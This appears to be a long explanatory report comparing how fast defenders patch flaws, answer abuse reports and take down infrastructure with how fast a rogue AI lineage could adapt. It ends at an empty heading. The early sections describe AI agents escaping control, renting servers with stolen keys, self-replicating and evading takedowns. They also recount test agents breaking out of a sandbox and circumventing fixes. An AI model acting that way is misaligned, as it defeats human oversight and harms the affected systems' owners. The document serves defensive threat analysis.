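# How fast defenders patch, answer abuse reports and take down infrastructure, compared with how fast rogue AI could adapt

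## What is being timed, and why it bears on rogue AI

Network defenders spend much of their time stopping harm that has already begun. They patch software that attackers are exploiting, close servers that criminals rent, cancel stolen keys, seize the machines behind botnets (networks of infected computers under one operator) and freeze stolen money. Researchers have timed this work since at least 2007, mostly to learn how to fight fraud and spam. Their measurements are now also relevant to rogue AI, a term *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) uses for AI that has escaped human control and pursues its own goals. Anyone trying to stop such a system on the open internet would start with these methods and need to use them faster than the system could recover.

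Firewalls and malware detection are essential but may not be enough, especially if an AI system gains control of substantial resources before anyone notices, according to *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research institute RAND (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025).

### An agent on a rented server

Suppose an AI agent, a language model connected to software that lets it act, rents a server from a hosting company. The server runs the agent's program and stores its memory, but the model runs on an AI company's computers. The agent reaches the model with a stolen API key, a string of characters that identifies a customer's account. It pays for the server in a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency designed to hold the value of a dollar.

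The example is invented, but its parts have precedents. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had a key of this kind stolen in March 2026. An attacker found a researcher's exposed server, asked the agent running there to reveal its key, and used up about $600,000 worth of model credits over three weeks. The developer Sigil has published an open-source agent that is meant to pay for its own computing, under the rule that it stops existing if it cannot. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) list services that already accept cryptocurrency for model access and servers, though they acknowledge that no fully self-sustaining agent yet exists.

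Different defenders control the different things the agent relies on. The hosting company can close the server. If it ignores complaints, the firm that sells it network capacity can disconnect it, and if the agent uses a domain name, the registrar that sold the name can suspend it. *Abuse Reporting and the Fight Against Cybercrime* (Jhaveri, Cetin and colleagues, 2017) describes this same set of intermediaries for human crime. The key's rightful owner, or the AI company that issued it, can revoke the key. The stablecoin's issuer can freeze the agent's address so that the tokens no longer move, but bitcoin has no issuer that could do this.

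These removals also take effect at different speeds. The agent loses access to its model as soon as it loses its key, although the server keeps running. If it loses its money, it can carry on until the rent is due. Closing the server destroys the program and memory unless a copy exists elsewhere, and any surviving copy can still use the key and money.

### Five stages of a response

Each of these defences has five stages. Someone notices the abuse (detection) and tells whoever controls the resource (report). That person or company decides what to do (decision), then closes, patches, revokes or freezes something (action). The harm then either decreases or does not (effect). *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), written for the US standards agency NIST, uses the broader headings detect, respond and recover,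 which suit a single organisation dealing with its own incident. The finer division helps here because different organisations often handle different stages, and delays may occur at any stage.

At METR, nearly all of the time was spent on detecting the misuse. Staff were used to heavy model traffic and odd error messages, and the key had no spending limit. Once they recognised the misuse, they immediately cut off the researcher's access, stopped the server and replaced its credentials. METR controlled both the server and the key, so it did not have to persuade anyone else to act.

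An abuse report is a notice to a hosting, cloud or domain company that a customer's resource is causing harm. An average-sized provider can easily receive thousands a day, according to Jhaveri and colleagues. Most action on these reports is voluntary, and some providers choose not to act.

The decision stage can be just as slow inside one company. OpenAI (2026) announced in July that models it was testing for hacking ability had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's later technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June about agents probing the internal network. Responders traced the activity to a test, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents carried on until they overloaded an internal software service on 4 July. OpenAI took that service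 offline the next day, eight days after the first alert, so the whole delay came after detection. A year earlier, Somani and colleagues had described the same gap across the industry, where developers had no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should set off an emergency response.

The events that followed show why effect needs to be timed as a separate stage. OpenAI deployed fixes on 5 and 6 July and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. By 8 July the agents had found a new way to pass messages through the same kind of service and had reached the public internet. If only completed actions were recorded, the fixes would be counted as a success.

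### Where the clock starts and stops

A response interval is the time from a stated starting event to a stated defensive action. Whoever measures it chooses both events, and in the OpenAI case different choices give very different intervals. The table takes its dates for the second phase of the incident from OpenAI's technical report. The later end point is the day OpenAI shut down a leftover checkpoint (a saved version) of the model family involved.

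| Clock starts | To first containment, 20 July | To shutdown of the leftover checkpoint, 29 July |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet, 8 July | 12 days | 21 days |
| Agents first run commands on Hugging Face's servers, 11 July | 9 days | 18 days |
| Alert at OpenAI, 19 July | 1 day | 10 days |

A company measuring its own security team would naturally pick the bottom row, while a victim would care more about the middle one. The victim here, Hugging Face, also had a response time of its own. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that its staff had detected and responded to the intrusion earlier that week, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

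Studies of phishing, in which fraudsters imitate a bank or shop to collect passwords, show the same spread over thousands of cases. In *Sunrise to Sunset*, Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020) followed visits to fake pages imitating one financial company. The average attack lasted 21 hours from first victim to last. Detection came nine hours after the first victim's visit, and browser warnings took another seven hours to reach their peak. The defence therefore took seven hours counted from detection but 16 counted from the first victim, by which time most of the attack was over. Neither figure measures when the page went offline, which can be much later.

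### Averages, curves and unfinished cases

Suppose a researcher reports five servers, and the hosting companies shut them down after 1, 2, 3, 4 and 90 hours. The median, the middle value when the cases stand in order, is 3 hours. The mean, the total divided by the number of cases, is 20 hours. Both are correct, but the median describes a typical server, and the mean is much higher because one company left a server running for almost four days.

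Real response times are often skewed in this way. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *7 Days Later*, checked 286,237 phishing addresses every half hour and found that the sites lasted a mean of 54 hours but a median of only about five and a half. They started timing when an address entered a shared industry list, so they missed any time the site had already spent online. They stopped when the site failed to respond, whether a hosting company had removed it or the fraudsters had abandoned it.

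A survival curve plots the share of cases still unresolved at each moment, which avoids having to choose an average. For the five servers, it drops to 20% by the fourth hour and stays there until the ninetieth. A case is censored when observation ends before the case does. A researcher who stopped watching after two days would know only that the fifth server lasted longer than 48 hours. Leaving that server out would cut the mean from 20 hours to 2.5. This is one of several estimation errors that can make defenders look faster than they are.

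### Lineages and adaptation cycles

The long tail matters more when the software on the server can copy itself. A rogue AI lineage is an AI agent running outside anyone's control, together with the copies descended from it. A person might release one deliberately, or an agent might start copying itself unprompted. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) treats these as separate threats.

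Qu and colleagues set out how copying changes the defender's task. When a human sponsor supplies everything an agent needs, shutting down the process or revoking its credentials ends it. An agent that earns its own money but lives on one host dies with that host. Once it can rent new servers and move its keys and memory to them, no single closure is enough, and the lineage can persist when

λ_spawn > λ_takedown,

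where λ_spawn is the rate at which new working copies start and λ_takedown is the rate at which defenders remove them.

Suppose each of the five servers hosts a copy that starts a successor every 10 hours on average for as long as it runs. With a mean life of 20 hours, a copy leaves two successors on average, and the lineage grows. Someone who used the median of 3 hours instead would get 0.3 successors and wrongly expect the lineage to die out. The mean is the right figure for this calculation, and most of it comes from the one slow host.

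The calculation assumes that defenders remove copies one at a time. If every copy depends on the same stolen key, revoking that key stops them all. Qu and colleagues see a similar weak point in copies that share a wallet. Copies that each carry their own model don't have this weakness. For example, the worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), which spread through an isolated test network, had no single point of failure.

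Recovery involves adapting as well as copying. An adaptation cycle is the time a lineage needs to change its behaviour or setup and resume after meeting an obstacle. Qu and colleagues describe this work as a loop in which the agent observes a problem, proposes an update, tests it, deploys it, monitors the result and rolls the update back if it fails. How long the loop takes depends heavily on what has to change.

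Rewriting a prompt or swapping a tool requires neither new hardware nor a seller's consent. OpenAI's agents changed their method of passing messages within about a day of the tests restarting. Moving to a new host takes more steps because the agent must find a seller, pass its sign-up checks, pay, transfer its files and start again. Hugging Face's intruders did something similar when they worked from many short-lived environments and moved their control channel between public services.

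Retraining a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, is a much larger job. It requires the weights themselves, suitable processors, data and a way to check that the new version has not lost old abilities. Qu and colleagues regard reliable self-modification as an open problem even for smaller changes, such as updates to an agent's memory and strategies. The agent in the opening example could not retrain its model because the AI company holds the weights.

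These timescales can be hard to tell apart from outside. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, by the software developer Willison (2026), draws on a company presentation and reports that OpenAI began training the persistent model behind much of the July activity on 11 June. OpenAI's own account adds that agents had an unintended message board and internet access during this training. So the change of method on 8 July may have drawn on weeks of training, even though it looks like a one-day adaptation.

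A lineage can also change without any copy in it adapting. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that copies that are better at evading detection will outlast the others. Takedowns contribute to this selection when they are incomplete, because they leave behind the copies that are hardest to find.

### Evidence borrowed from human crime

Nearly all the defender times come from cases with human attackers, so applying them to rogue AI is an inference by analogy. In OpenAI's announcement of the July incident, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called it "possibly the first of its kind". Even that incident did not involve a rogue lineage in the sense used here, because OpenAI could shut down the models once it understood what they were doing.

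The analogy between human attackers and rogue AI is strongest where defenders would not know or care who the attacker was. A complaint about a server sending malicious traffic goes to the same inbox whether a person or a program rents the server, and a slow company will probably be slow in both cases. The analogy is weaker once defenders know the attacker is an AI, because they might give it higher priority than any spammer. That would help if the usual delay comes from overworked staff, but much less if it comes from a company's indifference or the need for a court order. The attackers also differ. Police can arrest a botnet's operator, and some phishing sites disappear because their owners have finished with them, but neither would happen with an AI agent trying to stay online.

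Defenders are also getting faster. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 logged events from the intrusion, and reported finishing in hours what would usually take days. But the company still relied on other people's decisions for anything outside its own systems. Older figures may therefore overstate some delays and understate others, probably by different amounts at each stage.

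No single kind of evidence covers all five stages. Researchers have timed AI agents copying themselves and getting around obstacles, mostly in controlled tests. There are seven main kinds of evidence on how fast defenders act.

| Evidence | What investigators can time | What they cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet telemetry: data from many organisations' machines | From a flaw's disclosure or official listing to its repair | Machines outside the monitored group |
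| Notification experiments: researchers send reports and watch | From report to reply or removal | Deliberations inside the company |
| Seized company records | From receipt of a report to a message to the customer | Practice at other companies |
| Planted keys, leaked on purpose | From leak to first misuse, and to the provider's restriction | Leaks in places the researchers did not try |
| Case histories of botnet takedowns | Preparation, seizure and the operators' return | Operations that never became public |
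| Before-and-after series of attack volumes | How far attacks fell and when they recovered | What else changed at the same time |
| Public cryptocurrency ledgers | The moment of a freeze and of each transfer | When the issuer first learned of the address |

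## How long organisations take to patch flaws already under attack

Besides renting servers, a rogue AI lineage could break into other people's, as the worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* did on its test network. Software flaws are the most common way in, and were the starting point of 31% of the breaches in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, up from 20% a year earlier. Patching, which means installing a supplier's corrected software, closes these openings but does not remove an intruder who is already inside. Patching times therefore measure how long machines stay open to attack, and an attack may last much longer.

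The most urgent flaws are in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of flaws attackers have used. In February 2026 the catalogue held 1,517 entries, about one in every 200 flaws ever published, according to Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026). Qualys sells software that finds and patches flaws, so it has a commercial interest in what its figures seem to show. It also supplied much of the data behind the Verizon report.

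### Flaws patched on every machine

Verizon, a US telecommunications company, has published its report for 19 years, using data from almost a hundred contributors. The 2026 edition came out in May and covers incidents from 1 November 2024 to 31 October 2025. For its patching study, Verizon combined results from vulnerability scanners, which check machines for known flaws, at more than 13,000 organisations. The study counted every flaw the scanners found that CISA had listed by the end of 2025, however old, so it isn't limited to the dates used for incidents.

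Organisations patched 26% of these flaws on every affected machine, down from 38% a year earlier. They left 16% unpatched on every affected machine, up from 12%. They patched the remaining 58% on only some machines, which could mean 999 laptops out of 1,000 or just one. The share of machines patched is therefore much higher than 26%.

The median time to full remediation rose from 32 days to 43. Verizon counts from when a scanner detects the flaw. Judging by its chart label, it calculated a median for each of 10,597 companies and then took the median of those. A flaw has no completion date until someone patches the last machine, so the 43-day figure apparently leaves out flaws that companies had not finished patching. The median organisation also had 16 KEV flaws to patch, up from 11 the year before.

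### The survival curve

Verizon also analysed just over a billion records from Qualys, covering more than 10,000 organisations. Each record is an instance, meaning one flaw on one machine. Verizon counts time from the day CISA adds the flaw to its catalogue and plots a point on the curve for every week after that. An instance patched before the listing counts as closed on day 0. Each year in the table runs from November to October.

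| | 2021–22 | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instances | 68.7 million | 120.8 million | 295.8 million | 527.3 million |
| Still open at day 7 | 61.5% | 70.7% | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| Still open at day 28 | 44.6% | 34.8% | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Still open at day 91 | 32.4% | 19.4% | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| Still open at day 364 | 18.0% | 7.3% | 5.1% | 9.0% |

The first year makes a poor baseline because CISA had only just launched the catalogue. After that, patching improved for a year and then fell back to roughly its earlier level. In both 2022–23 and 2024–25, 35% of instances were still open at day 28, but because the total had grown, the number open rose from 42 million to 184 million.

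About 47 million instances, or 9%, were still open at day 364. That share had fallen by only 0.7 percentage points since day 280, and Qualys concludes that normal work will never clear these cases.

That conclusion is weaker than it looks. A flaw that CISA listed in October 2025 could not have been open for 364 days when Qualys published the curve in spring 2026. Yet Qualys counts 47.3 million instances open at day 364, close to the 47.1 million open when observation ended, which suggests that it treated anything not yet closed as open for the whole year. Qualys warns that short observation may make the tail look slightly better than it is. Counting this way would instead make the tail look worse and the end of the curve flatter, because some owners will have patched after observation ended. The rise at day 28 is more reliable evidence, since most of the flaws had been in the catalogue for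 longer than that.

The Qualys report also gives two different figures for the share of instances still open after about three months. The main part, which uses calendar years, has 11.9% open at 90 days in 2025, while the table above, from the appendix, has 20.6% at 91 days. The two-month difference between the years they cover is unlikely to explain the gap. Excluding the 47.1 million unclosed instances from the appendix data lowers 20.6% to 12.8%, so the main report's curve probably covers only completed repairs.

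The tail of unpatched flaws is useful to attackers, whatever its exact size. One of Verizon's research partners detected attacks on 991 flaws in the catalogue over 12 months. Attackers targeted nearly half of these almost every day, and only a fifth of that group dated from 2024 or 2025. An AI agent trying to break in would not need to discover new flaws.

### Why 9 days and 43 days can both be true

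Qualys also reports a median of 9 days from detection to closure, unchanged from the year before. Verizon's median rose from 32 days to 43, but the two medians aren't directly comparable because they measure the time to different events.

| Median, latest year | Clock starts | Clock stops | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 days (Qualys) | Scanner finds the flaw on a machine | Repair of that machine | Instances still open |
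| 13 days (Qualys) | CISA lists the flaw | Repair of that machine | Instances still open |
| 43 days (Verizon) | Scanner detects the flaw at a company | Repair of the company's last affected machine | Apparently, flaws not yet fixed everywhere |

Suppose a scanner finds a flaw on 100 machines at one company. Automatic updates fix 55 laptops within 9 days, staff fix most of the rest over the next three weeks, and one old server is not patched until day 43. The median time to patch a machine is 9 days or less, but the company takes 43 days to fix the flaw on every machine. Patching the server two weeks later would have raised that total to 57 days without changing the median.

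Follina, a flaw in a Microsoft support tool that attackers could trigger with a Word document, affected more than 6,000 organisations in the Qualys dataset, with an average of about 400 vulnerable machines each. About 79% of those machines were still unpatched a week after disclosure, and 42% after 23 days. After a year, the average organisation still had 15 unpatched machines, so by Verizon's definition it would still not have fully remediated Follina.

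The two figures also weight companies differently. Qualys pools all machines, so a company with 100,000 affected computers counts a thousand times as much as one with 100. Verizon's median appears to count each company once. Some secondary accounts add to the confusion. For example, CIS's *Security Stagflation* gives the 43 days as a mean.

The 9-day median covers only the 480.2 million instances that were eventually closed. About 240 million of them were closed by day 9, which left about 54% of all 527.3 million instances still open.

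Qualys puts more emphasis on the mean time from detection to closure, which fell from 32.0 days to 23.6, and says that organisations moved faster on the flaws they fixed. Censoring may explain part of this fall, because the mean leaves out slow repairs that are not yet finished, and more of these are missing from the latest year than from earlier ones. The median is less sensitive to censoring, and it did not improve.

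### Patching ahead of the official list

Some organisations patch a flaw before CISA lists it as exploited. In 2024–25 they closed 63.7 million vulnerable instances before listing, 30% more than the year before. But total instances grew by 78%, so the share closed before listing fell from 16.6% to 12.1%.

Qualys sees the early repairs as deliberate work by well-run security teams that use threat intelligence. Some surely are, but others may be routine. A laptop that updates itself every month will often install a patch before the flaw is listed, even if nobody has thought about the flaw.

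The share also depends on when CISA lists a flaw. If attackers exploit a flaw sooner after disclosure, or before it, and CISA lists it sooner, even a diligent organisation has less time to patch first. The share could then fall even if organisations handle patching the same way as before.

The longer record is another reason for caution. The share fell from 22.5% in the first year to 6.3% in the second, then rose to 16.6% in the third, while the number of instances more than doubled. If rising volume were the main influence, the share should have fallen in the third year too.

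### Devices, sectors and sizes

The largest known differences in patching speed are between types of machine. Qualys examined 52 KEV flaws for which it had a complete attack timeline, though it acknowledges that this group may lean towards famous cases. Median closing times for flaws in endpoints (laptops, desktops and the programs on them) were consistently under 14 days, even where a single flaw produced more than 12 million instances.

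Organisations took far longer to patch infrastructure. The median was 232 days for a flaw in Cisco IOS XE, which runs routers and switches, and 231 days for one in F5 equipment, which manages network traffic. It was 125 days for a flaw in WebLogic, a platform for business applications, and 116 days for one in Veeam's backup software. Restarting such a system can interrupt a service many people depend on, so organisations test the patch, get approval and wait for a scheduled maintenance period. Many also install these updates by hand.

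The mean time to patch can be several times the median. For Spring4Shell, a flaw in a toolkit for Java applications, the median was 49 days and the mean was 266. A minority of neglected machines accounts for most of the exposure, as the slow hosting company did in the earlier example of five servers.

Firewalls and remote-access gateways face the internet directly and lead into internal networks. Attackers had exploited most of those in the sample before the flaw became public, so even immediate patching would have come too late for the first victims.

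Tenable, another security software vendor that supplies Verizon with data, grouped KEV flaws by product. Its *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) ranks development tools highest for unremediated machines, followed by hypervisors, which run several virtual computers on one physical machine, and tools for managing computers remotely. In nearly every category, more than half of the affected machines were unremediated. Qualys's high closure rates could be consistent with this if most of its instances are on ordinary laptops and desktops, which would outweigh the slower categories in the overall total.

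Fixing some security weaknesses depends more on making decisions than on installing software. Verizon found that in cloud accounts run by other companies' suppliers, half of the problems with multifactor authentication, the requirement for a second proof of identity at login, were resolved within about a month. Resolving half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions took almost eight months. Someone has to work out which employees and programs need each permission, and few people have the time or knowledge to do it.

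Evidence by sector is less direct. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026) reports that 38% of breaches in manufacturing began with an exploited flaw, compared with 34% in education, 22% in finance and 20% in healthcare. Slow patching could contribute to the high figures, but the percentages cannot be used to rank sectors by patching speed, because they could also reflect older equipment, attackers' preferences or differences in how common other routes in are, such as staff mistakes.

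Organisation size affects these figures mainly through which organisations the samples include. Verizon's charts cover about 515,000 pairings of an organisation with a flaw, across about 13,800 organisations. The mean is about 37 flaws per organisation and the median is 16, so a minority of organisations account for much of the total. Qualys's customers include most of the Fortune 100. Small firms that have never bought a scanner are missing from the samples, and they probably patch no faster than firms that have.

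### A fixed limit or too much work

On both Qualys clocks, roughly 60% to 70% of instances were still open after a week in all four years. Verizon suggests that this may be a first measurement of a "speed of light" for patching, a theoretical limit on how fast organisations can patch. The report's lead author, Alex Pinto, was more definite at the launch, saying "We have reached the speed of light," as quoted in IT Brew's *By the numbers*. He linked the limit to the volume of flaws.

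Verizon's text applies the limit to patching processes in general. Abbasi (2026), a research head at Qualys, links it more clearly to humans in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, describing a limit on any process that depends on human triage and approval. Abbasi recommends automated patching, which Qualys sells.

Qualys mixes two explanations for slow patching when it compares defenders to an engine that runs at a steady speed while its load grows. One is a fixed delay, in which testing, approval and maintenance windows take a certain time whether a company has ten flaws to fix or a thousand. The other is a shortage of capacity, in which staff can handle only so many repairs and the rest queue up.

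The first-week figures fit a fixed delay better than a fixed capacity. The share of instances still open seven days after detection was 62.1%, 63.5%, 58.3% and 60.2% in the four years, while the number of instances grew nearly eightfold. A team with a fixed capacity would have closed a shrinking share. The number closed by the seventh day after listing rose from about 26 million to 168 million, with no sign of a ceiling.

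The decline in 2024–25 looks more like a capacity problem, as the median organisation had nearly 50% more KEV flaws to patch. But the number of instances had grown even faster the year before, by 145%, and patching improved at every point on the curve. Limited capacity can explain the decline only if organisations had slack until 2024 and then used it up. Tod Beardsley, who formerly led CISA's vulnerability response section, takes roughly this view in runZero's *Beyond bugs* (2026), writing that organisations "seem to have hit maximum capacity in 2024". This is a reasonable guess, but it rests on a single bad year. A run of flaws in hard-to-patch equipment could have produced the same decline, and Verizon cautions that its methods find correlations and cannot prove causes.

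The number of instances is not a good measure of work either, because one automatic update can close thousands of them, while a single backup server may take someone a weekend to fix. The count also rises when a company scans more of its machines, even if no new flaw appears. The main part of the Qualys report attributes some of the growth to broader coverage of organisations, although its appendix says the number of organisations grew only modestly. The rise from 11 to 16 flaws at the median organisation is probably a better guide to the extra work than the 78% rise in instances.

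Between 2023–24 and 2024–25, the share of flaws still open a week after listing rose by 8.1 percentage points, while the share open a week after detection rose by only 1.9. The median time to patch rose from 10 days to 13 when measured from listing, but stayed at 9 when measured from detection. Once a scanner had found a flaw on a machine, the typical repair was therefore about as quick as before. Much of the slowdown came earlier, because fewer flaws were patched before listing and perhaps because scanners detected them later.

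Verizon's 43-day figure is therefore the best evidence that something slowed down after detection, and it suggests that the delay was in patching the last machines at each company. Overloaded staff might well cause this delay by fixing the easy or important machines on time and leaving the awkward ones. Longer waits for maintenance periods would have the same effect.

The contrast between devices suggests that the first-week limit depends on how organisations work. They patch endpoints with automatic updates in days but take months to patch routers. That gives some support to the case for automation, though a median of "under 14 days" does not establish that automated patching beats the one-week figure. Neither company compares automated and manual patching on the same kind of machine. Abbasi's claim that no incremental investment in staff, tools or process can close the gap goes well beyond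 the data.

Both datasets stop in 2025. Verizon notes that AI was already speeding up the discovery and use of flaws in early 2026, and Tenable warned in May that AI might find them faster than organisations could patch. An increase in flaws would help to tell the two explanations apart. If capacity is the constraint, the share fixed within a week of detection should fall. If the delay is constant, that share should stay near 40%. Even then, the number of machines open to attack would grow with the number of flaws.

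## How soon flaws are exploited, and what official deadlines require

Slow patching does the most harm when attackers move quickly. Time to exploit is the time from a flaw's patch or disclosure to its first known use in an attack. Mandiant, the Google business that investigates break-ins, counts from the patch. If a supplier releases a patch on 10 May and attackers first use the flaw on 15 May, the time to exploit is 5 days. If they first used it on 1 May, the time to exploit is −9 days, and researchers call the flaw a zero-day because attackers used it before a patch was public.

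The mean time from patch to first exploitation can be negative even when most flaws were patched before they were exploited. Suppose attackers first exploit nine flaws 3 days after each is patched, and a tenth 97 days before its patch. The mean is −7 days, but the median is 3 days.

### Mandiant's falling average

Mandiant's mean time-to-exploit was 63 days for 2018–19 and 44 days for 2020 and early 2021, according to *Time-To-Exploit*, a summary on the site of SoS-VO, a security research network. The mean fell to 32 days for 2021–22 and 5 days for 2023 (Help Net Security, *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*), then to −1 day for 2024 (Help Net Security, *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*). *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates −7 days for 2025.

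Kutscher, who runs Mandiant's consulting arm, takes this to mean that attackers routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists. They were already doing so when the mean was 63 days. *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020) examined 60 flaws from 2018 and 2019, and 58% were zero-days. In 2023, the share was 70% of 138 flaws.

Attackers also show little sign of having got faster at using flaws once a patch was out. In the 2018–19 group, they used about 29% of these flaws within a week of the patch and about 64% within a month. For 2023, CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* gives 29% and 56%. Both groups are small (roughly 25 and 41 flaws), so the difference at one month means little.

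The larger change was in flaws that attackers began exploiting late. The 2018–19 group included flaws catalogued in 2010 and 2012 that attackers were first seen exploiting in 2019. The 2023 group contained only flaws disclosed that year, so it could not include delays of several years. A single flaw first exploited nine years after its patch adds about 55 days to the average delay for 60 flaws. If Mandiant counted such flaws in its 63-day figure, much of the later fall is due to a change in which flaws it included in the average.

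The latest drop in the mean could come from a few flaws. If the 2025 sample was about as large as the 138 flaws of 2023, a six-day fall in the mean amounts to 828 days across the whole sample. Nine flaws could account for all of it if attackers exploited each one about three months earlier. The number of zero-days does not explain the trend, since Google counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, and the mean first turned negative in 2024, when the count was lowest.

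The first attack is also hard to date. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) describes criminals exploiting Oracle's business software from 9 August 2025, weeks before Oracle had a patch. It also reports suspicious activity from 10 July, and counting from then would make the time to exploit 30 days more negative. Mandiant uses the first reported attack, and in its 2023 analysis it assumed the latest plausible date when a source gave only a vague one, such as "mid-July". Exploitation therefore probably begins earlier than the published dates, and better detection can lower the mean time to exploit even if attackers behave as before.

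The series is weak evidence of how much attackers have sped up, but better evidence that defenders had no head start on most of the exploited flaws Mandiant studied, even in 2018.

### Counting from publication

VulnCheck, a security company, keeps a much broader list of exploited flaws than CISA does. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 884 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in 2025, more than half as many as CISA had listed in total by February 2026. VulnCheck measures the time to exploitation from the publication of a flaw's CVE record, its entry in the public numbering system for flaws. It uses that date as a stand-in for when defenders learn of the problem.

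On this measure, attackers exploited 29% of the 2025 flaws on or before the day of publication, up from 23.6% in 2024. The share fell to 23.4% in the first half of 2026, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026). Over the same period, the median time from publication to listing as exploited fell from 120 days to 80. Attackers may have been quicker to exploit flaws that were already public, although VulnCheck found that the number exploited within 31 days held steady at roughly 200.

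VulnCheck's median of 80 days is compatible with the mean of −7 days because the two figures describe different sets of flaws. VulnCheck adds a flaw whenever it first sees evidence of attacks, even if the flaw has been public for years. A third of its entries for early 2026 were flaws in content management systems, the software behind many websites. VulnCheck also counts days from the flaw's publication, which may come before or after the patch. Its median is probably more relevant to someone running an ordinary website.

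Rapid7 (2026), another security company, looked only at newly disclosed flaws rated at least 7 out of 10 for severity. It confirmed attacks on 146 of them in 2025, up from 71. It also found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its listing in CISA's catalogue fell. This could be because CISA learned of attacks and listed flaws more quickly, as well as because attackers were faster.

The number of published flaws has grown faster than the number exploited. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck found the first evidence of exploitation for 495 flaws (*The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*, 2026). That was equal to 1.4% of the number published, down from 1.9% a year earlier, which implies that about 35,000 flaws were published in those six months.

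VulnCheck attributed 1,061 of these flaws to AI-assisted discovery, and attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%. Garrity argues in Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* that frontier models are, for now, more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. The count gives only modest support to this. It includes only flaws whose discovery was publicly credited to AI, so it omits any that attackers found with AI and kept secret. Many of the 1,061 may also be too recent for attackers to have used them.

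### From discovery to patch

None of these periods includes the time a supplier takes to fix a flaw after someone finds it. Metrick and colleagues measured the part of that time after disclosure. Suppliers released a patch 9 days later on average, and on the same day in 59% of cases. One Windows flaw, disclosed in December 2018, had no patch until May 2019.

A patch released the day a flaw is publicly disclosed may still have taken months to write, because researchers often report flaws privately and wait for the supplier to finish the patch before either side announces the flaw. The time from disclosure to patch is then zero.

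AI has made this private stage more important because it can find flaws faster than people fix them. Anthropic's Glasswing project uses AI to look for flaws in other people's software. VulnCheck reviewed the project's public ledger and counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, the people who look after a program's code (*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026).

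Only about 4% of the reported flaws were marked as fixed. This count was taken on one date and doesn't show how long repairs take, because a flaw reported the week before counts the same as one reported months earlier. Some maintainers may also have released fixes that the ledger did not yet show. Still, if other people or a rogue AI lineage can run a model of similar ability, they could find some of the same flaws while maintainers are working through the backlog of thousands of reports.

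### The three-day rule

On 10 June 2026 CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which sets patching deadlines for civilian federal agencies. It replaces two older directives, including the 2021 one that created the KEV catalogue. In its announcement, CISA (2026) warned that AI might further shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attack.

Each deadline depends on whether the machine is reachable from the public internet, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether attackers can automate the whole attack, and whether a successful attack gives them partial or total control. The table condenses the 16 combinations of these factors in CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide to the directive.

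| Reachable from the internet | Attack can be automated | Control gained | Deadline if in KEV | Deadline if not in KEV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days and forensic check | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 3 days and forensic check | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 3 days and forensic check | 60 days |
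| No | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | No | Total | 14 days | Next major upgrade |
| No | No | Partial | 14 days | Next major upgrade |

Any three of the four factors (counting total control as the fourth) trigger a three-day deadline, so an agency may have to patch that quickly even if nobody has yet seen an attack. Agencies have at most 14 days to patch any flaw in the KEV catalogue.

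AI is more likely to change the automation factor than any other. In 2023 attackers quickly exploited a flaw in a WordPress payment plug-in that was simple and suited to automated campaigns. They took much longer to exploit a flaw in Fortinet's remote-access software, where an attack had to get past several layers of protection. If AI agents learn to carry out these harder attacks reliably, CISA would have to reclassify such flaws as automatable, and many deadlines would shorten.

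The directive gave agencies until 9 August (60 days) to update their procedures and until 7 December (180 days) to start meeting the deadlines. FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that approves cloud services, is requiring cloud companies to adopt matching rules by 7 December.

CISA was already setting very short deadlines during the phase-in. *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported one such order on Tuesday 27 October, covering PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. The extent of successful attacks was still unclear then.

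The new deadlines do not bind agencies until 7 December 2026, so it is too early to know how well agencies will meet them. Under the 2021 directive, agencies had to report their progress on KEV flaws but faced no penalty for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek. The new directive should produce better data. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, reports that agencies must send their patching status to CISA automatically, and that CISA will review the deadlines every year to decide whether to shorten them.

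### Is three days workable?

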